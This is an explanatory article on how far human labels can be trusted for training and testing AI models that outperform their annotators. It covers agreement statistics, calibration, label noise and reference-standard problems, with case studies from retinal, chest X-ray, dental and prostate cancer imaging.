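# Human labels when AI models outperform the labelers

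## What a label tells us, and when it stops helping

Developers use human judgments to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A radiologist might mark an X-ray as showing pneumonia, a mathematician might grade a proof, or a lawyer might pick the better of two draft answers. A judgment becomes a label when someone attaches it to an item and uses it to train or test a model, and the person or machine that gives it is an annotator. For most of the history of machine learning, human annotators were more accurate than models, so engineers lost little by treating their labels as the truth. On a growing number of tasks, models are now more accurate. When a model and a label disagree on these tasks, the annotator is wrong more often than the model, and a label that would once have corrected the model can mislead whoever trains or tests with it.

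Training adjusts a model's internal settings until its outputs match the labels, including the wrong ones. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) measured how much such mistakes can hurt systems that decide which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. They replaced the human labels in a widely used training corpus with labels from leading AI models, then retrained three older systems on it without otherwise changing them. The systems scored several points higher on test sets that had not been relabeled.

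Developers test a model by counting how often its outputs match a set of labels they treat as correct, called the reference standard or, for a set of questions, the answer key. A person may also label a single finished piece of work, such as a diagnosis about to reach a patient, to decide whether it should stand. Averaging over thousands of items can't help in that case, so the outcome depends on how much to trust the person's label relative to the model's output.

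### Accuracy, agreement and error

Accuracy is how often a label matches the truth, while agreement is how often two annotators give the same label. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) criticize many benchmarks for confusing the two, and they ran a small experiment in which both could be measured. They generated pictures of scattered shapes by computer, so the exact counts were known, and asked ten online workers which color, or which shape, occurred most often. The workers were right about 84% of the time on color and 54% on shape, where they had five shapes to choose from.

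On most real tasks, nobody has the counts, and the only available measure is how often annotators agree. Agreement still puts an upper limit on accuracy. If two annotators are each right with probability *a*, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least *a*² of the time, so they agree at least that often. Annotators who agree on 81% of items are therefore at most 90% accurate. They may be much less accurate, since two people can agree on a wrong answer.

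Some agreement is also luck. Suppose two readers each call a random 95% of X-rays normal without looking at them. They will agree on 90.5% of the images. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. These two readers get a kappa of 0. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, automated labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims, also about 90%. But with four possible labels, chance would have produced a match only about a quarter of the time, so kappa was 0.87.

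Two labelers can have a high kappa and both be wrong. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading AI models gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, a kappa of 0.60. That was about three times the kappa between the two human annotators, but the labels the models agreed on did not closely match either annotator's. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the models were noticing something the annotators missed or were both making the same mistake.

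Labeling errors can be noise or bias. Noise differs from annotator to annotator, so it mostly averages out when ten people label the same item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another, because of fatigue or distraction. Bias is error that annotators share, as when an ambiguous claim misleads all of them in the same direction, so adding more annotators doesn't reduce it. The arithmetic below assumes independent errors, meaning that once the truth of an item is fixed, one annotator's mistake carries no information about another's. Real annotators often break that assumption, and correcting for it takes other methods.

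A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. A rubric for replies to a patient with chest pain might include points for advising emergency care and for asking when the pain began. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model then learns to produce answers that score highly. If raters prefer answers that sound confident, the model learns to sound confident. Some of these ratings express a preference, for which "accuracy" may have no clear meaning, so what follows covers only labels that can be true or false.

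### Testing a model against imperfect labels

Take a yes/no task. The model is right with probability *m*, the labels are right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The model's output can match the label in two ways. Both may be right, which happens with probability *ma*. Or both may be wrong, with probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*), and since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, they then match as well. So

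measured accuracy = *ma* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*).

If a model is 98% accurate and the labels are 90% accurate, the model's measured accuracy is 0.882 + 0.002 = 0.884. A second model that has learned to copy the labelers, including their mistakes, scores 1.00, almost twelve points higher, although it is right only 90% of the time.

Even a perfect model would score only 0.90 in this test. A score well above the labels' accuracy is a warning, because a model can reach it only by making the same errors as the labels. *TamilEOT* (2026) applies this reasoning to a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. It estimates, from 197 clips checked by one listener, that the labels are 97.1% accurate. The best model scored 86.13%, about 11 points lower, so better labels were not yet the urgent need.

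Word-sense labels already need rechecking. The leading models in the study by Philippov and colleagues score near 95%, and the top three model families are statistically indistinguishable. The study started with a benchmark of 4,917 items that other researchers had already corrected once. A panel of models flagged 363 items as suspicious, and three professional lexicographers then reviewed them independently, without knowing which sense was the existing label. Their votes changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. In one sentence, about talks that had gone on "for the past week", the old label was the sense "seven consecutive days starting on Sunday". All three lexicographers chose "any period of seven consecutive days", which the benchmark had been marking as wrong.

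In making these corrections, the lexicographers reviewed only items whose labels differed from the models' answers. A label could therefore change only to a reading that at least one leading model had given, and the number of errors among the unreviewed items is unknown. The lexicographers also disagreed with each other a good deal. Their kappa on the hard items was 0.537, which suggests that some of the dictionary's distinctions are finer than competent readers can draw.

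A more general form of the formula covers annotators who do not err equally in both directions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI models that judge other models' answers, and the algebra is the same for people. If a judge accepts a correct answer with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability *α*, the share of answers accepted is *sm* + *α*(1 − *m*). Setting *s* = *a* and *α* = 1 − *a* gives the simpler version. The judge's usefulness depends on the gap *s* − *α*, which can be small even when overall accuracy is high. For example, a judge who accepts every answer from a 98%-accurate model is right 98% of the time but cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones.

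### When one labeler disagrees with the model

With the same 98% accurate model and 90% accurate labels, the two disagree on 11.6% of items. The model is right and the label wrong on 9.8% of all items, so a developer who assumed that every disagreement was a model error would be mistaken 84% of the time.

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a single label should change our confidence in a model's answer. Suppose a calibrated model is 95% sure of its answer, and one labeler who is 90% accurate disagrees. Before the disagreement, the odds that the model is right are 19 to 1. The labeler contradicts a right answer one time in ten and a wrong answer nine times in ten, so a contradiction is nine times as likely if the model is wrong. Dividing the odds by nine gives 19 to 9, so the probability that the model is right is still about 68%.

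If a second, independent labeler also disagrees, the odds that the model is right fall by another factor of nine, to 19 to 81, which is a probability of 0.19. So it takes two labels to overturn the model in this case. A single label overturns a calibrated model only if the labeler's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence on that item. If the model's confidence is 99%, two disagreeing labelers who are each 90% accurate lower the probability that it is right to 0.55, and a third lowers it to 0.12.

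This argument depends heavily on the model being calibrated. Choi and colleagues asked eight current models for their confidence on a hard benchmark of questions with images, and all eight were overconfident on average. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated on a companion set of text questions, overstated its accuracy by 10.1 points. If a stated 95% really means 85%, one dissenting labeler lowers the probability that the model is right to 0.39, and we should side with the labeler after all. Stated confidence did tend to rise with accuracy, so it is somewhat useful, but someone has to check it against known answers before using it to overrule a labeler.

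Image classification shows how disagreement accumulates in practice. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that annotators sorted into 1,000 classes, and two later teams relabeled its 50,000 validation images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used these relabelings to see what happens to the labels that models reject. Across the whole set, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among images that one standard classifier gets wrong, the figure is 28%. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison get wrong, it is 61%. (The other relabeling puts the first and last figures at 15.7% and 69%.)

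When a single model disagrees with an ImageNet label, the model is still more likely to be wrong, but a label that every model disagrees with is usually bad. If the 66 models made errors independently, nearly all the labels they unanimously rejected would be wrong. More than a third of those labels were correct, so the models clearly share errors. Many of the correct labels were also for photographs of several objects, where the label names one object and a model may reasonably name another. Guo is mainly concerned with benchmark builders, who often make a test harder by keeping only the items that models fail, and collect wrong labels in the process.

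### Three meanings of "noise"

People sometimes say that expert labels are "turning into noise" as models improve. This can mean three different things, and one can be true of a label even if the others aren't.

Labels that are less accurate than the model can still be worth keeping, even for training. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2021) proves that labels with errors train a classifier exactly as well as true labels if annotators err in proportion to the real difficulty of each case. For example, if 70% of a group of similar-looking scans are malignant and annotators call such scans malignant 70% of the time, many individual labels will be wrong. But the labels will have the same statistical relationship to the scans as the true diagnoses do, so a classifier learns the same rule from either. In the paper's simulated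 dataset, 24% of the labels were wrong in this harmless way. Several such labels per item can be more informative than one true label, because together they show how uncertain the case is.

The condition is demanding because it assumes that annotators have similar skill and err only because cases are difficult, which excludes careless or misinformed annotators. Still, the result shows that labels that are often wrong can be useful.

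The phrase can also mean that a label cannot change a decision alone. The 90% labeler's disagreement did not overturn the 95% model's answer, but it lowered the probability that the answer was correct from 0.95 to 0.68. Agreement would have raised it to 0.994. A hospital might reasonably send every case below 0.90 to a second reader, so the label could still determine whether the case is reviewed again.

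A label is noise in the strict sense only if it carries no information. On a yes/no task with equal error rates for both answers, this happens at 50% accuracy, where the label is as likely to contradict the model when the model is right as when it is wrong, so a contradiction doesn't change the odds that the model is right. Below 50%, the label is useful again if we know to reverse it.

A reference standard can stop being useful even when every annotator is an expert. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) model an expert's agreement with the majority label as the toss of a biased coin. If experts typically split three to two, another expert matches the majority with probability 0.6 and has less than a 2 in 100,000 chance of matching at least 80 labels out of 100. If nine in ten experts typically agree, that chance is 99%. The theory held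 up on chest X-rays that five radiologists had labeled. Three other radiologists matched the majority about 95% of the time where the five were nearly or fully unanimous, and about 63% where they had split three to two. As the split approaches even, experts score no better than someone tossing a coin, so a test made of such items cannot separate skilled readers from unskilled ones.

Labels lose their value well before their accuracy falls to chance. The measured-accuracy formula can be rewritten as (1 − *a*) + *m*(2*a* − 1), so each point of real improvement in the model adds only 2*a* − 1 points to its test score. A five-point lead of one model over another shows up as four points with 90% accurate labels and as one point with 60% accurate labels. Random scatter in a test score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so detecting the smaller gap as reliably as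 with perfect labels takes about 1/(2*a* − 1)² times as many labels.

The same rule applies to a vote on a single item. Each independent label moves the tally toward the correct answer by 2*a* − 1 on average. After *n* labels, the expected lead is *n*(2*a* − 1) and the random scatter is about √*n*, so the lead exceeds the scatter only when *n* is greater than 1/(2*a* − 1)².

| Accuracy of each label | Share of a real gap that the test shows | Labels needed, relative to perfect ones |
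|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

For very good models, the table understates the disadvantage of imperfect labels. When a model is 98% accurate, its measured accuracy varies little with perfect labels, so about 200 of them are enough to estimate it with a standard error of one percentage point. The same precision takes about 1,600 labels that are 90% accurate, or about 60,000 that are 60% accurate. These figures assume that the labels' accuracy is known exactly. Choi and colleagues show that estimating it adds uncertainty that more labels from the same annotator cannot remove.

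Experts can fall at the lower end of this range. In *DeepFact* (2026), researchers with doctoral-level expertise checked claims in AI-written research reports on topics they had published on. They knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing. They got 60.8% of the test claims right. On a yes/no task with equal error rates, you would need about 21 times as many labels of that accuracy as perfect ones. Collecting that many is expensive, and may be impossible where only a few people in the world know the subject, but the labels are still not noise in the strict sense. The monetary value of such a label depends on how much a better decision is worth.

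### Models that beat the experts they imitate

The idea that a machine might learn from experts and then surpass them predates modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a parolee would offend again. Grove and Meehl (1996) recount in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula did at least as well in every case, though the professionals often had more information. Of the 136 studies they counted themselves, 64 favored the formula, 64 found roughly equal accuracy and 8 favored the professional.

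Those formulas mostly drew on known outcomes or on earlier research about what predicts them, which are better sources than the experts' opinions. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, instead tested formulas fitted to the experts' own judgments. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge, from the results of a personality questionnaire, how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted that person's ratings from the questionnaire's 11 scores, without using the true diagnoses. He then compared each psychologist and formula against the diagnoses, and the formula did better in 86% of the pairs. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. Formulas fitted to only a tenth of the cases still did better in 72% of the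 comparisons on the remaining cases.

A formula fitted to people's ratings can be more accurate than the ratings because people apply their own rules inconsistently. They get tired or distracted and rate similar patients differently. A formula fitted to hundreds of ratings applies the same rule every time, but it also leaves out any real insight that a linear rule cannot express. By Goldberg's equation, consistency added about 0.07 to the typical correlation and the lost insight subtracted about 0.05. The net gain was small, and it came from fitting the formula only to the less accurate human labels.

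The gain came only from removing noise. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average reached 0.35, better than the typical formula. Fitting a formula to that average brought no further gain (0.33), because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A simple formula derived from actual diagnoses reached 0.44. Part of the gap between 0.35 and 0.44 probably reflects beliefs about the questionnaire that the psychologists shared, and a model trained only on their ratings learns those beliefs too.

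## Eye scans and chest X-rays judged against other doctors

Goldberg could check his psychologists against the patients' diagnoses, but developers who test a model on medical images can often check it only against another doctor's reading of the same image. Researchers have measured how much doctors' readings of retinal photographs and chest X-rays differ, and what happens to models trained on them.

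### How far expert readers disagree

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can blind people with diabetes. Doctors screen for it by photographing the retina and grading the picture on a five-point scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The difference between mild and moderate can depend on whether a red dot is a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a vessel) or a small bleed.

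*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) used a large collection of retinal photographs that 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time. Doctors who graded a photograph twice repeated their earlier grade only 70.7% of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from individual doctors being inconsistent. Other studies found similar disagreement. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022), three graders all agreed on 56% of images, split two to one on 39%, and gave three different grades to 5%. In *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts When Screening* (2025), 23 optometrists and ophthalmologists matched a dataset's official grade in 64.8% of readings, but in only 37.5% when that grade was "moderate". They did better (86.3%) on the simpler question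 of whether the patient needed a referral.

How much doctors agree on a chest X-ray depends heavily on what they are looking for. For *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation* (Tanomkiat, Timsina and colleagues, 2026), six thoracic radiologists, each with at least 15 years' experience, read 1,097 X-rays from Thailand, with about three readers per image. *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting* (Navuluri, Kipchirchir and colleagues, 2026) compared three readings of 240 X-rays from a Kenyan hospital, two from radiologists and one from a pair of lung physicians. All of these readers worked from photographs of the films.

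| Finding | Kappa, Thailand | Kappa, Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Cavity | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Scarring (fibrosis) | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Nodule or mass | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 0.20–0.33 | 0.16 |
| Calcification | 0.16 | not reported |

Raw agreement would hide some of this disagreement. The Thai radiologists agreed 91% of the time about enlarged lymph nodes in the center of the chest, yet kappa was only 0.20, because they rarely reported any. Some differences are too large to be slips. One radiologist reported a nodule or mass in 56% of readings and another in 5%, though they saw similar shares of tuberculosis patients, so they must have been using different definitions.

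### How a network can beat its teachers

Goldberg's formulas were only slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Guan and colleagues showed that the gain can be far larger when the labelers' errors are random. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, for which the right answers are known, and tested it on others. With correct training labels, it misread 1.01% of the test digits. When they replaced half the training labels with random wrong digits, the error rate rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%.

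The network did so well because the errors were unrelated to the images. When 80% of labels are wrong, a picture of a 3 is labeled "3" in 20% of cases and as each of the nine other digits in about 9%. Nothing in the picture indicates which 3s were mislabeled, so the network can't learn to reproduce the errors. Its best guess for anything that looks like a 3 is the most common label, which is correct. However, the network needs many more examples when the labels are this noisy. Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 of these labels carry about as much information as 1,150 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels worked as well.

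Doctors' errors are harder to handle because each doctor has habits. The usual approach is to train on the average of each image's grades, which discards who gave which grade. Guan and colleagues kept that information. Their network had a shared part that analyzed the photograph, followed by 31 separate outputs. Thirty of these each predicted a particular doctor's grade, and the last represented all the doctors who had graded fewer than 1,000 images. If only two doctors had graded a training image, training adjusted only those doctors' outputs and the shared part. After training, the network could produce 31 simulated opinions on any photograph, including ones that most of the doctors had never seen.

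Averaging the simulated opinions removes much of what is peculiar to each doctor. The team then gave each simulated doctor a weight. For every training image, they adjusted the weights so that the combined predictions for doctors who had not graded it came closer to the grades from those who had. On 3,547 test images, the ordinary network disagreed with the reference grade 23.83% of the time. Averaging the simulated doctors reduced this to 21.86%, and weighting them to 20.58%. A long-established statistical method, which estimates each doctor's reliability and cleans up the labels before training, lowered the ordinary network's rate by only 0.09 points.

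The reference grades came from three retina specialists who discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. Guan and colleagues removed from the training data all grades by doctors who had also graded test images, so the network could not score well by learning those doctors' habits. But they compared networks only with each other and never tested the doctors. Two doctors agreed 55.4% of the time, so by the rule that agreement is at least the square of accuracy, a typical doctor was at most about 74% accurate. The network matched the specialists' grades 79.4% of the time, which is higher, but the two figures come from different sets of images.

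Another problem is that the network learned to give more weight to simulated doctors that helped predict their colleagues' opinions. A doctor who was right when most colleagues were wrong would therefore have been given less weight.

### Voting and discussion

In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested how much it helps to use more readers when single readings are unreliable. They divided nine radiologists into two groups and had a panel of three from each group read each of 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. The members of each panel first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements anonymously online. The two panels never communicated, so comparing their answers shows whether a different set of doctors would have produced the same reference standard.

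The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works better when different people read different images. "Any of three" means the panel reports a finding if at least one reader saw it.

| Finding | Single reader | Majority vote | Any of three | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
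| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voting improved reproducibility for every finding. Discussion then improved it a lot for fractures and edema, but hardly at all for the rest. Readers who miss a fracture usually accept it when someone points it out, so marking a fracture as present if any reader said "yes" worked as well as a discussion and took much less work. Reproducibility for nodules got slightly worse after discussion because one panel tended to settle on "maybe", which the analysis counted as a yes.

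In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs alone and then discussed their disagreements. Their consensus became the reference standard, which contained 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. Each specialist working alone had caught between 74% and 82% of these cases. A majority vote would have caught 88%, so the remaining 25 cases were found only through discussion. Three general ophthalmologists who graded the same images caught about 75% each and 84% by majority vote. More than a third of the differences between their majority grade and the consensus came from missed microaneurysms, and a fifth came from disagreements over dust or lens marks.

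The same study tested a model trained on 1.6 million images with ordinary grades. The team used consensus grades on just 3,737 images to choose its settings. The model caught 97% of the moderate or worse cases, far more than any of the doctors. But the team had set it to flag cases readily, and it wrongly flagged about 8% of the other patients, while each ophthalmologist wrongly flagged between 1% and 2.5%. Counting both kinds of error, the model got 129 images wrong, and the published rates imply that the individual ophthalmologists each got roughly 65 to 90 wrong. Krause and colleagues concluded that the model was about level with individual doctors, which seems fair. Its mix of errors may well be better for screening, since a missed case can lead to loss of sight, while a false alarm leads to a second look.

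The reference standard also affected how much the model appeared to improve. The team measured how well each version ranked diseased eyes above healthier ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against the specialists' majority vote, the score rose from 0.952 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the final one. Against the consensus, it rose from 0.942 to the same 0.986, so the majority vote, a cruder standard, had understated the improvement by about a quarter.

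### The circular reference standard

These retinal models are outdated, and their scores indicate little about what current systems can do, but the method of testing has changed less. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* (2025) compared ChestEye, a commercial product that reads chest X-rays, with thoracic radiologists, using specialists' own written reports as the reference standard. In that design, if the software finds something the specialist overlooked, the finding counts as a false alarm.

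A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Readers answer a yes/no question about chest X-rays, and 15% of the images mislead every reader toward the wrong answer. Each reader also slips at random on one image in ten, giving the opposite of the answer they would otherwise give. Three annotators are scored first against a single reader, and then against an ideal panel whose discussion has removed every slip.

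| Annotator | Right about the patient | Matches a single reader | Matches the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reader | 78% | 82% | 90% |
| Model that learned the readers' shared rule | 85% | 90% | 100% |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 78% | 85% |

The perfect model scores lowest in both tests. When judged against the panel, it scores below an ordinary reader who is wrong about more than a fifth of the patients.

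The model in the middle row matches readers more often than they match each other, and it is more accurate than they are. But we can't infer its greater accuracy from its agreement alone, because the readers share some errors. The inference would be sound if all errors were independent, since a model's agreement with readers would then rise steadily with its accuracy. Suppose instead that a model follows the readers' rule but makes its own mistakes on a further 8% of images, all of them ordinary ones. It will match a reader about 84% of the time, still more often than the readers match each other, but it will diagnose about 77% of the patients correctly, slightly fewer than they do.

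Circular testing is common in at least one specialty. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the root tips of teeth. In 33, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image given to the model, and in one more the source could not be determined. Only six used an independent check on whether disease was present at the time. These proportions may not hold for the whole literature, because the search was not designed to be exhaustive.

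Sometimes a model's own output helps determine the label it is scored against. In a study by Ndiaye and colleagues, a commercial program and 11 veterinary radiologists read X-rays from 50 dogs and cats. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in a commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, point out that the correct reading was defined as the majority opinion of the radiologists and the program together. If four radiologists split evenly on a case, the program's reading would break the tie and automatically count as correct. The radiologists' readings also helped set the labels they were scored against, so neither side's score measures accuracy. Even with this help, the program detected only 69% of the abnormal findings.

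A less obvious version of this problem appears in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), a study of a national eye-screening program. When the algorithm and the local grader agreed on an image that no specialist had adjudicated, the study used their shared grade as the reference. If both made the same mistake on such an image, both were scored as correct.

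### Whether adjudication fixes it

A careful panel of experts can fix much of what is wrong with reader-based testing. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, four panels using an online tool each agreed with a baseline panel at a kappa between 0.92 and 0.96. This form of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it runs high. Discussion, unlike voting, can also let one reader who is right overturn two who are wrong. In one of Duggan's cases, two of three radiologists had called a heart normal until the third measured it and convinced them otherwise.

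In both Duggan's study and Krause's, readers went back only to images on which they had disagreed, so if three specialists overlooked the same nodule, nobody looked again. Specialists are also likely to share some errors. The retina specialists found that dust and lens marks looked like disease in image after image, because the same speck stays on the lens. A network can learn this kind of error from the doctors' labels, since the marks are visible in the picture.

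Panels can also agree on a convention that another panel would reject. Krause's specialists used yellowish deposits near the center of the retina as a sign of swelling there. In one dataset the deposits counted if they lay within two disc diameters of the center (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), and in another only within one. An eye with deposits between those limits would be positive in the first dataset and negative in the second, even if all the specialists agreed each time. Duggan's panels differed in a similar way, with one still reporting five of the six findings more often than the other after discussion, in 25 to 66 more X-rays per finding.

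Near-unanimity within a panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would reach the same answer. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) cites a chest X-ray study in which adjudication raised consensus among radiologists from 41.8% to 96.8%. Duggan's panels also settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds, yet agreement between panels on nodules was only 0.33.

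Errors that come from the image itself are the hardest to remove. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study of human cadavers in which a single digital dental X-ray revealed 27% of the root-tip inflammation visible under a microscope, while a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. Suppose a model matches 90% of the lesions that readers report on such X-rays, has a 2% false-positive rate measured against their reports, and otherwise imitates them. It would then detect about 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or 26%, of the actual disease. A real model might do better or worse, depending on whether it can detect what the readers miss.

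One family of commercial dental software has been tested both ways. When judged against two people's readings of the same X-rays, it detected 92.3% of lesions. When judged against three-dimensional scans that two specialists had read without seeing the software's output, it detected 47.9% of diseased teeth, while clinicians detected 65.3%. The first test covered only 60 teeth and the two tests used different patients, so the reference standard may not explain the whole gap. Only the second test could have shown whether the software was better than the clinicians.

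Labels based on outside evidence can still depend on readers' judgment. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) used CT scans to establish what was wrong with each patient, and readers then decided which of those problems were visible on the ordinary X-ray. If developers score a model only on the visible problems, it gets no credit for detecting any that readers can't see.

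The Thai X-rays came with laboratory tests for tuberculosis, which don't depend on anyone's reading of the image. In 7.6% of the readings of patients with confirmed tuberculosis, the radiologist had called the X-ray unremarkable. Some of those X-rays may show no trace of the disease, but if others do, a model that flagged them would be wrong according to the radiologists' readings and right according to the laboratory tests. Measured against the laboratory results, the six radiologists were between 84% and 90% accurate, so a model could score higher than they did, as it can on cancer images when it is scored against biopsies or survival records.

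## Cancer images judged against biopsy, follow-up and survival

Researchers can often check a reading of a cancer image without asking anyone else to read it. A biopsy can show whether a lump is cancerous, a tumor that every reader missed can later cause symptoms, and death certificates record who died of the disease. When a model disagrees with the experts, this evidence can show that the model was right.

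### Prostate grades and deaths from prostate cancer

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope. In the Gleason system, they sort cancerous tissue into patterns 3, 4 and 5, from least to most abnormal, and combine the patterns into one of five grade groups. Doctors use the grade to help decide whether to treat a cancer or only watch it. Pathologists often disagree about the grade. *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring* cites published disagreement rates of 30% to 53%.

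A grade is meant to predict how dangerous a cancer will be, so patients' later histories can show whose grades are better. Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, made this comparison on slides of whole prostates that surgeons in Graz, Austria, had removed between 1995 and 2014. They trained an AI system on 112 million small image patches from other hospitals. Pathologists had labeled each patch as non-tumor or as Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. The system then classified every patch of prostate tissue on each Graz patient's slides (a median of 29 per man) and calculated what percentage of his tumor belonged to each pattern. To turn these percentages into a risk score, the team fitted a formula to the men's deaths, leaving each man's data out of the fit used for his own score.

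They measured success with the C-index, which is based on all pairs of men in which one died of prostate cancer while the other was still under follow-up. It is the share of these pairs in which the man who died had the worse score, with ties counting as half. A C-index of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The original pathology reports included a grade for 1,517 of the men, 53 of whom later died of prostate cancer. The C-index was 0.79 for the reported grades and 0.87 for the AI's risk score. The size of this difference is uncertain because so few men died (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15). A continuous score has an advantage over five grades because it produces fewer ties, so the team also divided the AI's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the pathologists' groups. The C-index for these groups was 0.85. Of the 436 men the pathologists had put in the three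 highest-risk groups, the AI put 181 in its two lowest-risk groups, and none of those 181 died of prostate cancer.

### Where the AI's advantage came from

The AI learned to recognize the patterns only from pathologists' labels, yet it predicted deaths better than the pathologists' grades did. This is probably partly because it was more consistent than the pathologists, as with Goldberg's formulas.

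The AI also measures more finely, counting patches across some 30 slides, while a pathologist estimates the mix of patterns by eye and reports one of five groups. Finer measurement seems to help on biopsies too. In *Total Gleason pattern 4 length outperforms grade group and clinical models*, the total length of pattern 4 tissue in men with middling grades had a C-index of 0.716 for predicting recurrence, against 0.662 for the grade group. Some of the AI's lead in Graz may therefore reflect finer measurement more than better recognition of cancer.

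Fitting the formula to deaths gave the AI information that no pathologist's label contained. That information may have made little difference, because Wulczyn and colleagues reported similar results when they converted the percentages directly into grade groups.

The choice of comparison may matter more. The Graz grades came from routine reports written while the grading rules were changing, by pathologists other than those who labeled the training patches. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that the changing rules may have made the reported grades look worse, and they did not test the AI against specialists or a panel. So the study shows that a model trained on some pathologists' labels can outperform other pathologists' routine grades, but not that it outperformed the pathologists who labeled its training data.

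Oliveira, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Pathologist and Artificial Intelligence-based Grading for Prediction of Metastatic Outcomes*, found no advantage for the AI. Their system assigned only a grade group, based on one slide from each of 777 men whose prostates had been removed. Its C-index for predicting metastasis (spread to other parts of the body) was 0.77, the same as for a present-day pathologist, while the original grade for the whole prostate scored 0.78. We would expect this if much of the AI's lead in Graz came from measuring every slide and from a weaker comparison, though the two studies also used different AI systems and outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification*, a review of research from 2020 to 2025, lists several studies in which AI grading or similar tools equaled or beat pathologists or standard clinical methods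 at predicting long-term outcomes.

### The same comparison on biopsies

Most prostate cancers are first graded from a biopsy, in which a doctor takes thin cores of tissue with a needle. Fernandez-Mateos, Cresswell and colleagues (2024), in *Tumor evolution metrics predict recurrence beyond 10 years*, compared three sets of biopsy grades for 250 men with high-risk cancer. The men came from a single radiotherapy trial and had a median follow-up of about 12 years. One set of grades came from the pathologists who made the original diagnoses, one from a specialist who regraded every core in 2017 and 2018, and one from an AI. Only the AI's grade groups showed a statistically significant association with time to recurrence (p = 0.023).

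A significant result for the AI and two non-significant results for people don't establish that the AI was better, because that would take a direct test of the difference. None of the three sets significantly predicted metastasis.

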